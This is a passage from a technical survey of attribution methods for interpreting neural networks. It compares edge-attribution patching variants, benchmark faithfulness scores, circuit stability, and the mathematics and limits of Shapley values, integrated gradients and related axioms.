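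An exact path average should include flat regions, because the activation passes through them. Suppose the slope is zero in the first and last fifths of the line and constant in between, and the true effect is 1. The slope in the middle must then be 5/3. Averaging over the whole line correctly gives 1, while averaging only over the steep part gives 5/3. Like EAP-IG, EAP-GP loses completeness because it doesn't multiply each gradient by the movement at that step. Its rule also doesn't ensure that a fixed number of unit steps reaches the contrasting activation.

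Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested whether EAP-GP finds better circuits by comparing the three methods on GPT-2 small, keeping 2.5% of the edges.

| | Faithfulness, two names | Faithfulness, comparing years | Seconds, two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 |

Using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits less faithful, which would be surprising if the method were converging on a well-defined average. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the steps become unstable near the contrasting activation and that selecting edges by absolute score can add harmful edges to the circuit.

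*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) reports the opposite ranking. Elimadi fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 small, one normally and one to resist small adversarial changes to its embeddings, and measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against the logarithm of circuit size. This area would be about 10.4 if the circuits were perfect at every size. On sentences with two names, EAP-IG scored 0.87 on the normal model and 0.60 on the robust one, while EAP-GP scored −0.97 and −0.70. A negative area means that many of the circuits performed worse than the model does with every edge patched.

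EAP-IG still outperformed EAP-GP when Elimadi built the circuits so that they stayed connected. But he had no reference code for EAP-GP, computed one path at the input for all edges, and could not rule out a bug. His contrasting prompts also swapped the two names, whereas Zhang, Dong and colleagues introduced a third name. His results therefore neither confirm nor refute EAP-GP's advantage.

Elimadi's results for EAP-IG also show how strongly a circuit's size depends on the required faithfulness. The normal model needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. The robust model needed 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 edges for the same levels.

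### Two scores in one benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes instead of at a single size, and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio, on which GIM did well, is the area under the curve. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

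The two measures can rank circuits differently. Leaving out components that hurt the model's performance can raise a circuit's faithfulness well above 1, which increases the performance ratio even though the circuit no longer behaves like the model. On sentences with two names in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG's ratio is 3.20, meaning that its circuits recovered more than three times the full model's effect when averaged over circuit sizes.

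*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on test data hidden from participants. EAP-IG had a higher performance ratio than the plain gradient on all 11 combinations of model and task. On circuit-model distance, it was better on four, worse on three and tied on four. Averaging gradients along a path therefore reliably finds circuits that perform well, but does not reliably find circuits that behave more like the model.

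The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit, so it can test whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scored 0.44. The plain gradient scored 0.73, EAP-IG 0.71, and the variant that moves activations layer by layer 0.81.

Participants in the shared task improved the ratio mainly by combining or filtering existing scores. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from the plain gradient, EAP-IG, the layer-by-layer variant and a method that learns which edges to remove.

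| Performance ratio | EAP-IG | Combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, two names | 1.85 | 2.43 |
| Qwen-2.5, two names | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.16 | 1.19 |

Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some edges had positive EAP-IG scores on some prompts and negative on others. They resampled the training prompts, removed edges whose sign was unstable, and reserved a fixed part of each circuit for edges with positive scores. This raised the ratio on seven of the nine combinations they entered. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit-model distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG.

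### Circuits that change with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) examined this instability in more detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the effect's average size. For plain gradient estimates, it was often larger than the average. Some of the variation between prompts is therefore real, but the approximation makes it larger relative to the effect.

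Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new samples with replacement from the same prompts and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either one. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an overlap of 0.799. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap on resampled data is at least 0.8.

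The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. For the task of comparing years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each of seven combinations of gradient method, averaging rule and replacement activations gave a circuit. Six of these circuits gave different answers from the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, yet some shared less than a tenth of their edges with the most typical circuit. Very different sets of edges can therefore reproduce the model's answers about equally well.

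Their results for sentences with two names are harder to interpret. Overlap with the typical circuit fell as low as 0.071, but these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. These circuits fail at the task, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable a faithful circuit would be.

### Shared components and specific neurons

A stable circuit may still not be specific to its task. In their May 2026 study, Li and Subramani scored components or neurons separately on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of those that appeared in at least half of these selections. To test specificity, they set the activations in a task's circuit to zero and compared the drop in accuracy on that task with the drop caused by zeroing other tasks' circuits.

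| EAP-IG circuits | Heads and neuron layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and neuron layers were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons were more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. RelP showed the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 points for heads and layers and 26.8 points for neurons. These tests removed circuits by setting activations to zero, which is a different intervention from the patch that EAP-IG approximates, but replacing activations with averages led to the same conclusions.

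Neuron layers seem to account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks were neuron layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers do work that every task requires, such as retrieving stored knowledge. Learned features, a possible compromise between layers and neurons, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent in a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B.

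## Shapley values as averages of interventions

A Shapley value uses only runs in which each component is either fully patched or not patched at all, whereas a path average needs gradients at states partway between the clean and contrasting runs. The Shapley value is an average of real intervention effects, but it usually doesn't equal any one of them.

### Patching in every order

To find a component's Shapley value, a researcher patches all the components one after another, records how much the metric changes at that component's turn, and averages the change over all possible orders. Two components have two orders:

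| Order of patching | Product: components 1 and 2 | Backup: components 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Average | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

All four scores are 1/2, so Shapley values can't distinguish the product, where neither patch works alone, from the backup, where either patch is enough.

The general formula groups the orders by which components come before component i. Let v(S) be the change in the metric from patching exactly the components in a set S, and let |S| be the number of components in S. With n components in total, the Shapley value of component i is:

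φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three components, the isolated effect and the last-in effect each have a weight of 1/3, and the two effects measured after patching one other component each have a weight of 1/6.

When the starting point is a single baseline, such as the clean run, the method is called baseline Shapley. It takes no derivatives, so saturation and curvature can't make it inaccurate. But when components interact, a component's score equals its isolated effect or its last-in effect only by coincidence. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each of these two effects has a weight of 1/144 in a head's score, and the rest of the score comes from experiments that patch some but not all of the other heads.

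The group measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example with two players, the 26 circuit heads and the other 118. The circuit's Shapley value is about −3.5. Patching the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if they are patched before the circuit heads but raises it by 1.08 if they are patched after, so their Shapley value is −0.18. A score near zero can therefore be the average of two sizeable effects with opposite signs.

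### What the uniqueness theorem is about

As in cost sharing, completeness, linearity, dummy and anonymity together single out the Shapley value. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give a short proof:

1. Consider an all-or-nothing function, which is 1 if every component in some set R has its patch and 0 otherwise. Dummy gives the components outside R a score of zero. The members of R have identical roles, so anonymity and completeness give each of them an equal share of 1.
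2. Every function v is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing functions, so linearity fixes its scores too.

The product's v is the all-or-nothing function for both components, so each gets 1/2. The backup's v is the sum of the all-or-nothing functions for component 1 alone and component 2 alone, minus the one for both, so each component gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The Shapley value thus divides every interaction equally among the components involved.

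The theorem starts from a function v of sets, but a model takes numbers as inputs, and its formula doesn't define an output when one is missing. A researcher has to decide what leaving a variable out means, and the axioms don't constrain that decision. Gevaert and Saeys list 15 attribution methods that all use Shapley weights but differ in how they remove variables or in which behaviour of the model they explain.

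Shapley values also depend on which of the model's outputs is being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that the scores for one model can change sign, and the most important feature can change, depending on whether the explanation concerns the model's raw total, the probability computed from it, or the final yes-or-no decision. Suppose the total is 1 + x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. An S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability. If both inputs equal their means, their scores for the total are both 0, but the paper's formulas give scores of about 0.14 and 0.05 for the probability. Fixing an input at its mean leaves the expected total unchanged but reduces the total's spread, which raises the average probability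 because the curve is flattening there.

One well-known uniqueness claim is also false as stated. Lundberg and Lee, whose 2017 method SHAP made Shapley values popular in machine learning, claimed that three axioms single them out without a symmetry condition. These were completeness, a zero score for missing inputs, and consistency, which means that if an input contributes at least as much to every set in one model as in another, it can't score lower in the first. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, a method that always adds the variables in one fixed order. It satisfies all three axioms, but for x₁x₂x₃ it gives the last variable a score of 1 and the others 0. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives another counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored.

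### Three ways to leave a variable out

Sundararajan and Najmi compare three definitions of v for a model f and an input x:

- Baseline Shapley sets the variables outside S to their values in one chosen baseline.
- Random-baseline Shapley does the same for many baselines drawn from the data and averages the results.
- Conditional-expectation Shapley, the version that Lundberg and Lee proposed in theory, averages the model's output over the cases in the data that match the input on every variable in S.

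The conditional version can give credit to a variable that the model ignores. Suppose the model computes y², and the data contain three kinds of case, where ε is a tiny probability:

| Probability | x | y | Output, y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5 and the output at (5, 5) is 25, so the attributions to x and y must add up to 22.5. If x comes first, only the top row matches x = 5, so the average jumps to 25 and x gets all 22.5. If y comes first, y gets all 22.5. Averaging the two orders gives each variable 11.25, although x has no influence on the output. Random-baseline Shapley gives 0 to x and 22.5 to y.

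The Shapley axioms still hold here, but only for v. Learning x changes the conditional average, so x is not a dummy in v even though it is one in f.

Rare values make the problem worse. If each of an input's values is unique in the data, fixing any one variable identifies the case, so all the variables get equal scores whatever the model computes. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten variables, but the conditional version gave the other seven nonzero scores too. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Averaging over similar cases reduces this sensitivity, but the scores then depend on how similar the cases must be.

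Sundararajan and Najmi also report that the conditional version violates linearity, but their example changes the list of variables between models. They score y² with y as the only variable, which gives y 22.5, and then score y² + x with both variables, which gives each 13.25. If both variables are listed throughout, y gets 11.25 for the function y² and 2 for the function x, which add up to 13.25. The example shows that conditional scores depend on whether the researcher includes variables the function doesn't use.

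When the variables are independent, the conditional and random-baseline versions agree. When the variables are dependent, drawing their baseline values independently can change the attributions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the model computes x₁x₂. At (1, 1), baselines drawn from the real data give each variable 1/4. Baselines that draw the two values separately give each variable 3/8, because they include the mixed cases (0, 1) and (1, 0).

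### Conditioning or intervening

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that conditioning is the wrong operation, because learning the value of x₁ also changes what we should expect of every variable correlated with it. To learn what the model does with x₁, we need to set it to that value, which leaves the other variables as they were.

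Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the model. The features may affect one another, but we don't need to know how, because we can change one entry without changing the others. Averaging the model's output over the unconditional distribution of the remaining entries then gives the effect of the intervention. The SHAP software mostly computed this average already, but as an approximation to conditioning. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the average was the right thing to compute, that the theory behind the software was wrong, and that attempts to improve the software with better conditional estimates were a mistake.

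Janzing and colleagues also defended the interventional version against an objection about symmetry. Suppose the model computes x₁ + x₂, where the variables are independent and each is either 1 or 2. x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases, and x₂ is 2 in 10%. At (2, 2), x₁ scores 0.1 and x₂ scores 0.9, although the function treats them alike. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average should get more credit for an unusual output. The disagreement disappears with a single baseline, because the two variables then get equal scores whenever their baseline values are equal and their final values are equal.

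Their experiments are weaker evidence than the argument. The experiments used linear models and defined each variable's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. This is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so that method was bound to match the correct scores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then had hypothetical applicants replace their highest-scoring features with average values. Following the interventional scores lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional scores. This is guaranteed for their model because it is linear in the log odds, so each interventional score is the amount by which replacing that feature lowers the log odds.

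The conditional version did better when the goal was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model with a penalty that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because these scores spread credit to correlated genes the model had dropped. A different penalty, which lets the model spread weight over correlated genes, addresses the same problem without conditioning.

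Conditional Shapley values can give credit to variables that a model does not use, and researchers disagree about whether this is useful or misleading. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and conditional Shapley values gave some of the credit to body mass index, which was not an input. They suggest using such scores to check whether a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature that its designers left out. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same scores could convince an investigator that a fair model uses a feature it does not use.

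However, interventions can create inputs that never occur, such as a combination of height and weight that no person has, and the model's output on these inputs may be of little interest. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which intervenes on a feature but lets the features it causes respond, then divides the total effect into direct and indirect parts. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between these approaches a source of controversy.

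For components inside a network, we usually want to know what the model does with an activation, which favours intervening over conditioning. If two heads have strongly correlated outputs but only one affects the metric, conditioning would give credit to both, while patching gives zero to the head that has no effect. Patching also resembles the causal version, since later components recompute unless they are patched themselves. The objection about unrealistic inputs still applies, because most of the runs mix patched and unpatched activations.

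### Where integrated gradients agrees

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give the same scores when the function is multilinear, which means linear in each variable while the others stay fixed. Owen found the reason in 1972:

1. Patch each component at random, with probability tᵢ for component i. The expected metric is a multilinear function of these probabilities.
2. The slope of this function in tᵢ is the average effect of patching component i, given the random patches to the others.
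3. Let all the probabilities equal t, and average the slope as t goes from 0 to 1. The chance that a particular set of k other components has been patched is tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. The average of this over t is k!(n − k − 1)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight.

Baseline Shapley is therefore integrated gradients applied to the multilinear function that matches the metric at every combination of full patches. For the backup, that function is F itself, so the two methods give the same attributions. For the product, it is t₁t₂ instead of t₁²t₂, so the attributions differ.

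Sun and Sundararajan proved conversely that if the two methods agree for every starting point and end point, the function must be a multilinear function plus a sum of one-variable functions. Their proof for two variables shows how the scores can differ. The interaction is the integral, over the square of all values of t₁ and t₂, of the rate at which the slope in t₁ changes with t₂. Both methods give each component its isolated effect plus a share of the interaction. Integrated gradients gives component 1 the part from the half of the square where t₁ is larger than t₂, and gives component 2 the rest. Baseline Shapley gives each component half of the interaction, wherever in the square it arises.

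For the product, this rate is 2t₁, so the interaction is concentrated where t₁ is large, and two thirds of it falls in component 1's half of the square. Integrated gradients thus gives more credit to the variable with the larger exponent. Baseline Shapley does not depend on the exponents because it uses only the corners of the square, so replacing t₁² with any other function that runs from 0 to 1 would not change its scores. As in cost sharing, it satisfies demand monotonicity but not proportionality.

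The gap between baseline Shapley and integrated gradients may be small in fitted models. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU networks on data simulated from two known formulas. The methods agree exactly on the first formula, a sum of one-variable functions, but their scores differed slightly on the networks, which only approximated it. The methods already differed on the second formula, which included squares and maxima, and fitting a network added little to the difference. They recommend baseline Shapley for tabular data because it also works for models without gradients, such as decision trees. These tests had at most eight inputs, so they are weak evidence about language models with thousands of interacting components.

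### Computing and sampling

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the metric for all 2ⁿ sets of components, which is impossible for 144 heads. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the heads. Patching the heads in one order takes about 143 new forward passes and gives one measurement for every head, so 100 orders take about 14,300 passes per pair of prompts. Measuring all the isolated effects takes only 144 passes.

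The standard error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the backup function, component 1's contribution is 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 1/2. With 100 random orders the standard error is 0.05, and with 10,000 it is 0.005. Checking completeness doesn't reveal this error, because the contributions add up to the joint effect in every order. Running each sampled order in reverse as well eliminates the error if components interact only in pairs.

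Averaging over many baselines multiplies the number of runs. The conditional version is even harder to compute, because the researcher has to estimate how the missing variables depend on the known ones for every set of known variables. Chen and colleagues found that stronger correlations made sampled estimates converge more slowly, even for a linear model with normally distributed inputs.

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling method, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for one score per variable such that the scores of the variables in each set add up as closely as possible to v(S). The squared error for a set of k variables has this weight:

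(n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size k) × k × (n − k) ]

With four variables, each set of one or three has weight 1/4, and each set of two has weight 1/8. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the scores must fit those two exactly. A regression over every set gives the Shapley values, and KernelSHAP saves computation by using a sample of the sets.

Deep SHAP avoids most of the computation by applying Shapley values to one layer of a network at a time, but its scores then depend on how the network arranges the calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the function x₁x₂x₃, whose inputs change from all zeros to all ones. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, the layer-by-layer scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Baseline Shapley, applied to the whole function, gives each input 1/3 in both cases.

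### Banzhaf values and interaction indices

The Banzhaf value averages a component's effect over all sets of the other components, weighting each set equally. Political scientists use it to measure voting power, which they define as the probability that one member's vote decides the outcome when all combinations of the other votes are equally likely. In Owen's construction, the Banzhaf value is the slope at the midpoint, where every other component has a 50% chance of being patched.

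For two components, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same. For three components that matter only when all of them are patched, each Shapley value is 1/3, but each Banzhaf value is 1/4, because only one of the four subsets of the other two components contains both. The Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 rather than 1, so they violate completeness. They satisfy a different axiom, under which merging two components gives the pair the sum of their separate scores. Merging two of the three components gives the pair a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which equals 1/4 + 1/4. The pair's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values add up to 2/3.

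The weights also lead to different experiments. Among 144 heads, a random set for the Banzhaf value nearly always contains about half of the other heads, and the isolated effect has a weight of only 1/2¹⁴³. The Shapley value gives every set size equal weight. The Banzhaf value is easier to sample, since a run with a random set of patches provides information about every component at once. (Random sets can also reveal components that a gradient ranking misses.)

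Neither value shows whether a component works alone or with others. Interaction indices address this by giving scores to groups. For components i and j, after patching a set T of others, the interaction is:

v(T, i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

The indices average this quantity over T with different weights. With only two components, there are no others to average over, so the interaction is +1 for the product and −1 for the backup, whereas the Shapley values are the same for both functions. The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs also preserves completeness. For two components, it consists of the isolated effects and the interaction, which add up to the joint effect. The drawback is the number of scores, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs.

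### A test on learned features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of interventions inside GPT-2 small. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This dictionary had 32,768 features for the residual stream at layer 7. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

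The scores did not explain GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a sentence's sentiment from the features at its last token. One was linear and classified 76% of sentences correctly. The other was a network with 32 hidden neurons, which used 116 selected features and reached 74%. The test then had three steps:

1. Compute each feature's score for the probe's output with SHAP, integrated gradients and a single gradient, and average it over 2,000 sentences.
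2. Increase each of the 116 features in GPT-2 by an amount scaled to its usual activation, and measure the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".
3. Calculate the rank correlation between scores and changes, once for their sizes and once with their signs.

| Probe | Score | Size | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
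| Network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Network | Single gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 (both) and 0.41 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no individual result was significant after correction, although the average correlation for size was still 0.26 with the linear probe. For the network probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they identify causes.

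The lack of signed agreement has a simpler explanation in the linear case, where a feature's average SHAP score is its probe weight times the difference between its averages on the 2,000 test sentences and on 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is largely arbitrary. The sign of the probe weight is meaningful and did predict the direction of the effect.

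Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them on 100 sentences by setting features to zero one at a time. Among the features active in a sentence, the sentence's own scores had signed correlations with the measured effects of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network probe, while the averaged scores had −0.31 and −0.44. The individual scores predicted direction better, but still weakly. The averaged scores predicted size better for the network probe, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.08.

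Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. In 100 pairs they added a short clause containing a sentiment word, and in another 100 they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then measured how well the scores ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP reached 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The background may also contribute, because if a feature is rarely active, its background average is close to its value after the deletion switches it off.

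The SHAP scores are exact for the linear probe, and they describe how replacing the probe's inputs with background values changes its output, so these results don't show that Shapley values misjudge interventions. GPT-2 may contain sentiment information that a probe can read but that has little influence on GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful". A direct test would define v as GPT-2's own logit difference when some features are replaced and the others are left alone. Any remaining gap between a feature's exact Shapley value and its isolated effect would then be due to interactions between features.

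## What the axioms do not guarantee

The table compares the main methods against the axioms. "Relevance rules" refers to RelP, and the last column covers exact patching of one component at a time, as if it were an attribution method.

| | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley | Relevance rules | Exact single patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | no | yes | yes | no | no |
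| Dummy | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Demand monotonicity | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Proportionality | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Relevance rules fail symmetry because they depend on how the network arranges a calculation. If the network computes x₁x₂x₃ through two multiplication gates, halving the derivative at each gate gives the inputs the same unequal shares as Deep SHAP does.

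The gradient estimate satisfies more of these axioms than the experiment it approximates. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with a baseline of zero, it gives every input a score of 0 and still meets six of the seven requirements. Satisfying most of the axioms is therefore not evidence that an estimate is accurate. None of them requires a component's score to equal the effect of patching that component. Completeness only requires the scores to add up to the effect of patching all the components together. Dummy requires a score of zero for any component that has no effect, but other components can also score zero.

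### Completeness against isolated effects

No complete method can report isolated effects when these don't add up to the joint effect. Isolated effects add up to 0 for the product and 2 for the backup, but completeness requires a total of 1 for both. Last-in effects have the same problem, since they add up to 2 for the product and 0 for the backup.

Individual attribution scores can differ from the isolated effects even when both have the same total. In the function t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₁t₂ − t₂t₃, each isolated effect is 1 and the joint effect is 3, because the two interactions cancel. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both give t₁, t₂ and t₃ scores of 3/2, 1 and 1/2, respectively.

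Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on (x₁ + x₂)³ as the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (5, 1). The table also shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the input alone | 125 | 1 | 126 |
| Effect of changing the input last | 215 | 91 | 306 |
| Integrated gradients | 180 | 36 | 216 |
| Baseline Shapley | 170 | 46 | 216 |

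They find the integrated gradients result "a bit more principled", since it divides the total in proportion to the inputs. But for someone who wants to know what x₂ does alone, the answer is 1, and both methods give values far from that.

The mismatch can be large in a real network. In the group measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the isolated effects of the circuit heads and the other heads add up to −6.19, while their joint effect is −3.68. Complete scores for the two groups must add up to the joint effect, so at least one score must differ from its group's isolated effect by more than 1.25.

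Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This holds only if no intervention is specified. If the question is what happens when only component 1 of the product is patched, the answer is 0 whether or not one prefers methods that satisfy completeness.

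### An impossibility theorem for local behaviour

Even without interactions, completeness can also mislead about how a model behaves near its current input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring this behavior.

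With a single input feature, a complete method has no freedom at all. Its score must be f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare three functions that a small ReLU network can compute:

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Slope at 2 | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
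| 2ReLU(x) − 3ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All three functions receive the same score even though one rises near the input x, one is flat and one falls, so the score contains no information about a function's direction there.

Suppose a model is a sum of one function per feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. By linearity and dummy, feature j gets the score it would receive if fⱼ were the whole model, and by completeness that score is fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ). We can therefore replace an fⱼ that rises at xⱼ with one that falls there, and no feature's score changes as long as the two functions have the same values at xⱼ and x′ⱼ.

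Bilodeau and colleagues allow the baseline to be a probability distribution, as in SHAP, so the scores add up to the output minus its average over that distribution. The theorem then rests on two assumptions:

- The question concerns only a neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline distribution places some probability outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

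They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near x. A test takes the attribution scores and answers "falls" with some probability. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falls" among all the models that fall, and its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "rises" among all the models that rise. A user who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear method can achieve a higher sum. The core of the proof is short:

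1. Take a model that rises near x. Change one of its one-variable functions so that it falls there, and adjust it elsewhere so that its value at x and its average over the baseline distribution stay the same.
2. The two models now have identical scores, so the test answers "falls" with the same probability q for both.
3. The sensitivity is therefore at most q and the specificity at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1.

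This matters for recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision. Suppose x is a loan applicant's income on some scale, and the bank's model computes 2ReLU(x) − 3ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2, income has an attribution score of 1, but a slightly higher income would lower the model's output.

The theorem also applies to the search for spurious features, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. The function ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) equals 0 at both the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, so a complete method gives the input a score of 0, although the function has slope −1 around x = 2. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the score is 1, although the slope around x = 2 is 0. A low or high score therefore doesn't establish whether small changes to a feature affect the output.

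The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient at x, because the gradient doesn't satisfy completeness. In all of these examples the gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but it can fail over a wider neighbourhood. In the loan example, the slope at x = 2 is −1, even though the function rises between 0 and 1.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on eight datasets, with recourse and spurious features as the tasks. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the score threshold changes. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. They published the curves without summary figures, so the differences between methods are hard to quantify. They conclude that once a user has defined the task, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods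 that are more complex.

For the loan applicant, this means running the model on several slightly higher and slightly lower incomes and comparing the outputs. The number of runs needed depends on how wide the neighbourhood is and how quickly the function can change. Suppose the user knows that the slope never exceeds 10 and wants to confirm that the output stays within 0.1 of its current value while one feature moves by up to 1 in either direction. If the runs are spaced 0.02 apart, every point is within 0.01 of a tested one, so its output is within 0.1 of the tested output. Covering the range takes 101 runs, which confirm the bound if every tested output equals the current one.

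With the same spacing, varying two features together takes 10,201 runs, and varying three takes more than a million. Direct evaluation is therefore practical for narrow questions about one or a few features, but not for mapping everything the model does around an input. It also relies on the bound on the slope, because otherwise the output could spike between any two tested points.

### How far the theorem reaches

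Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over a class of models. The theorem shows that the class contains pairs of models that complete and linear scores can't separate, but it doesn't show how often training produces such pairs. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the two axioms don't conflict. The theorem limits what a user can infer from these methods' scores. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

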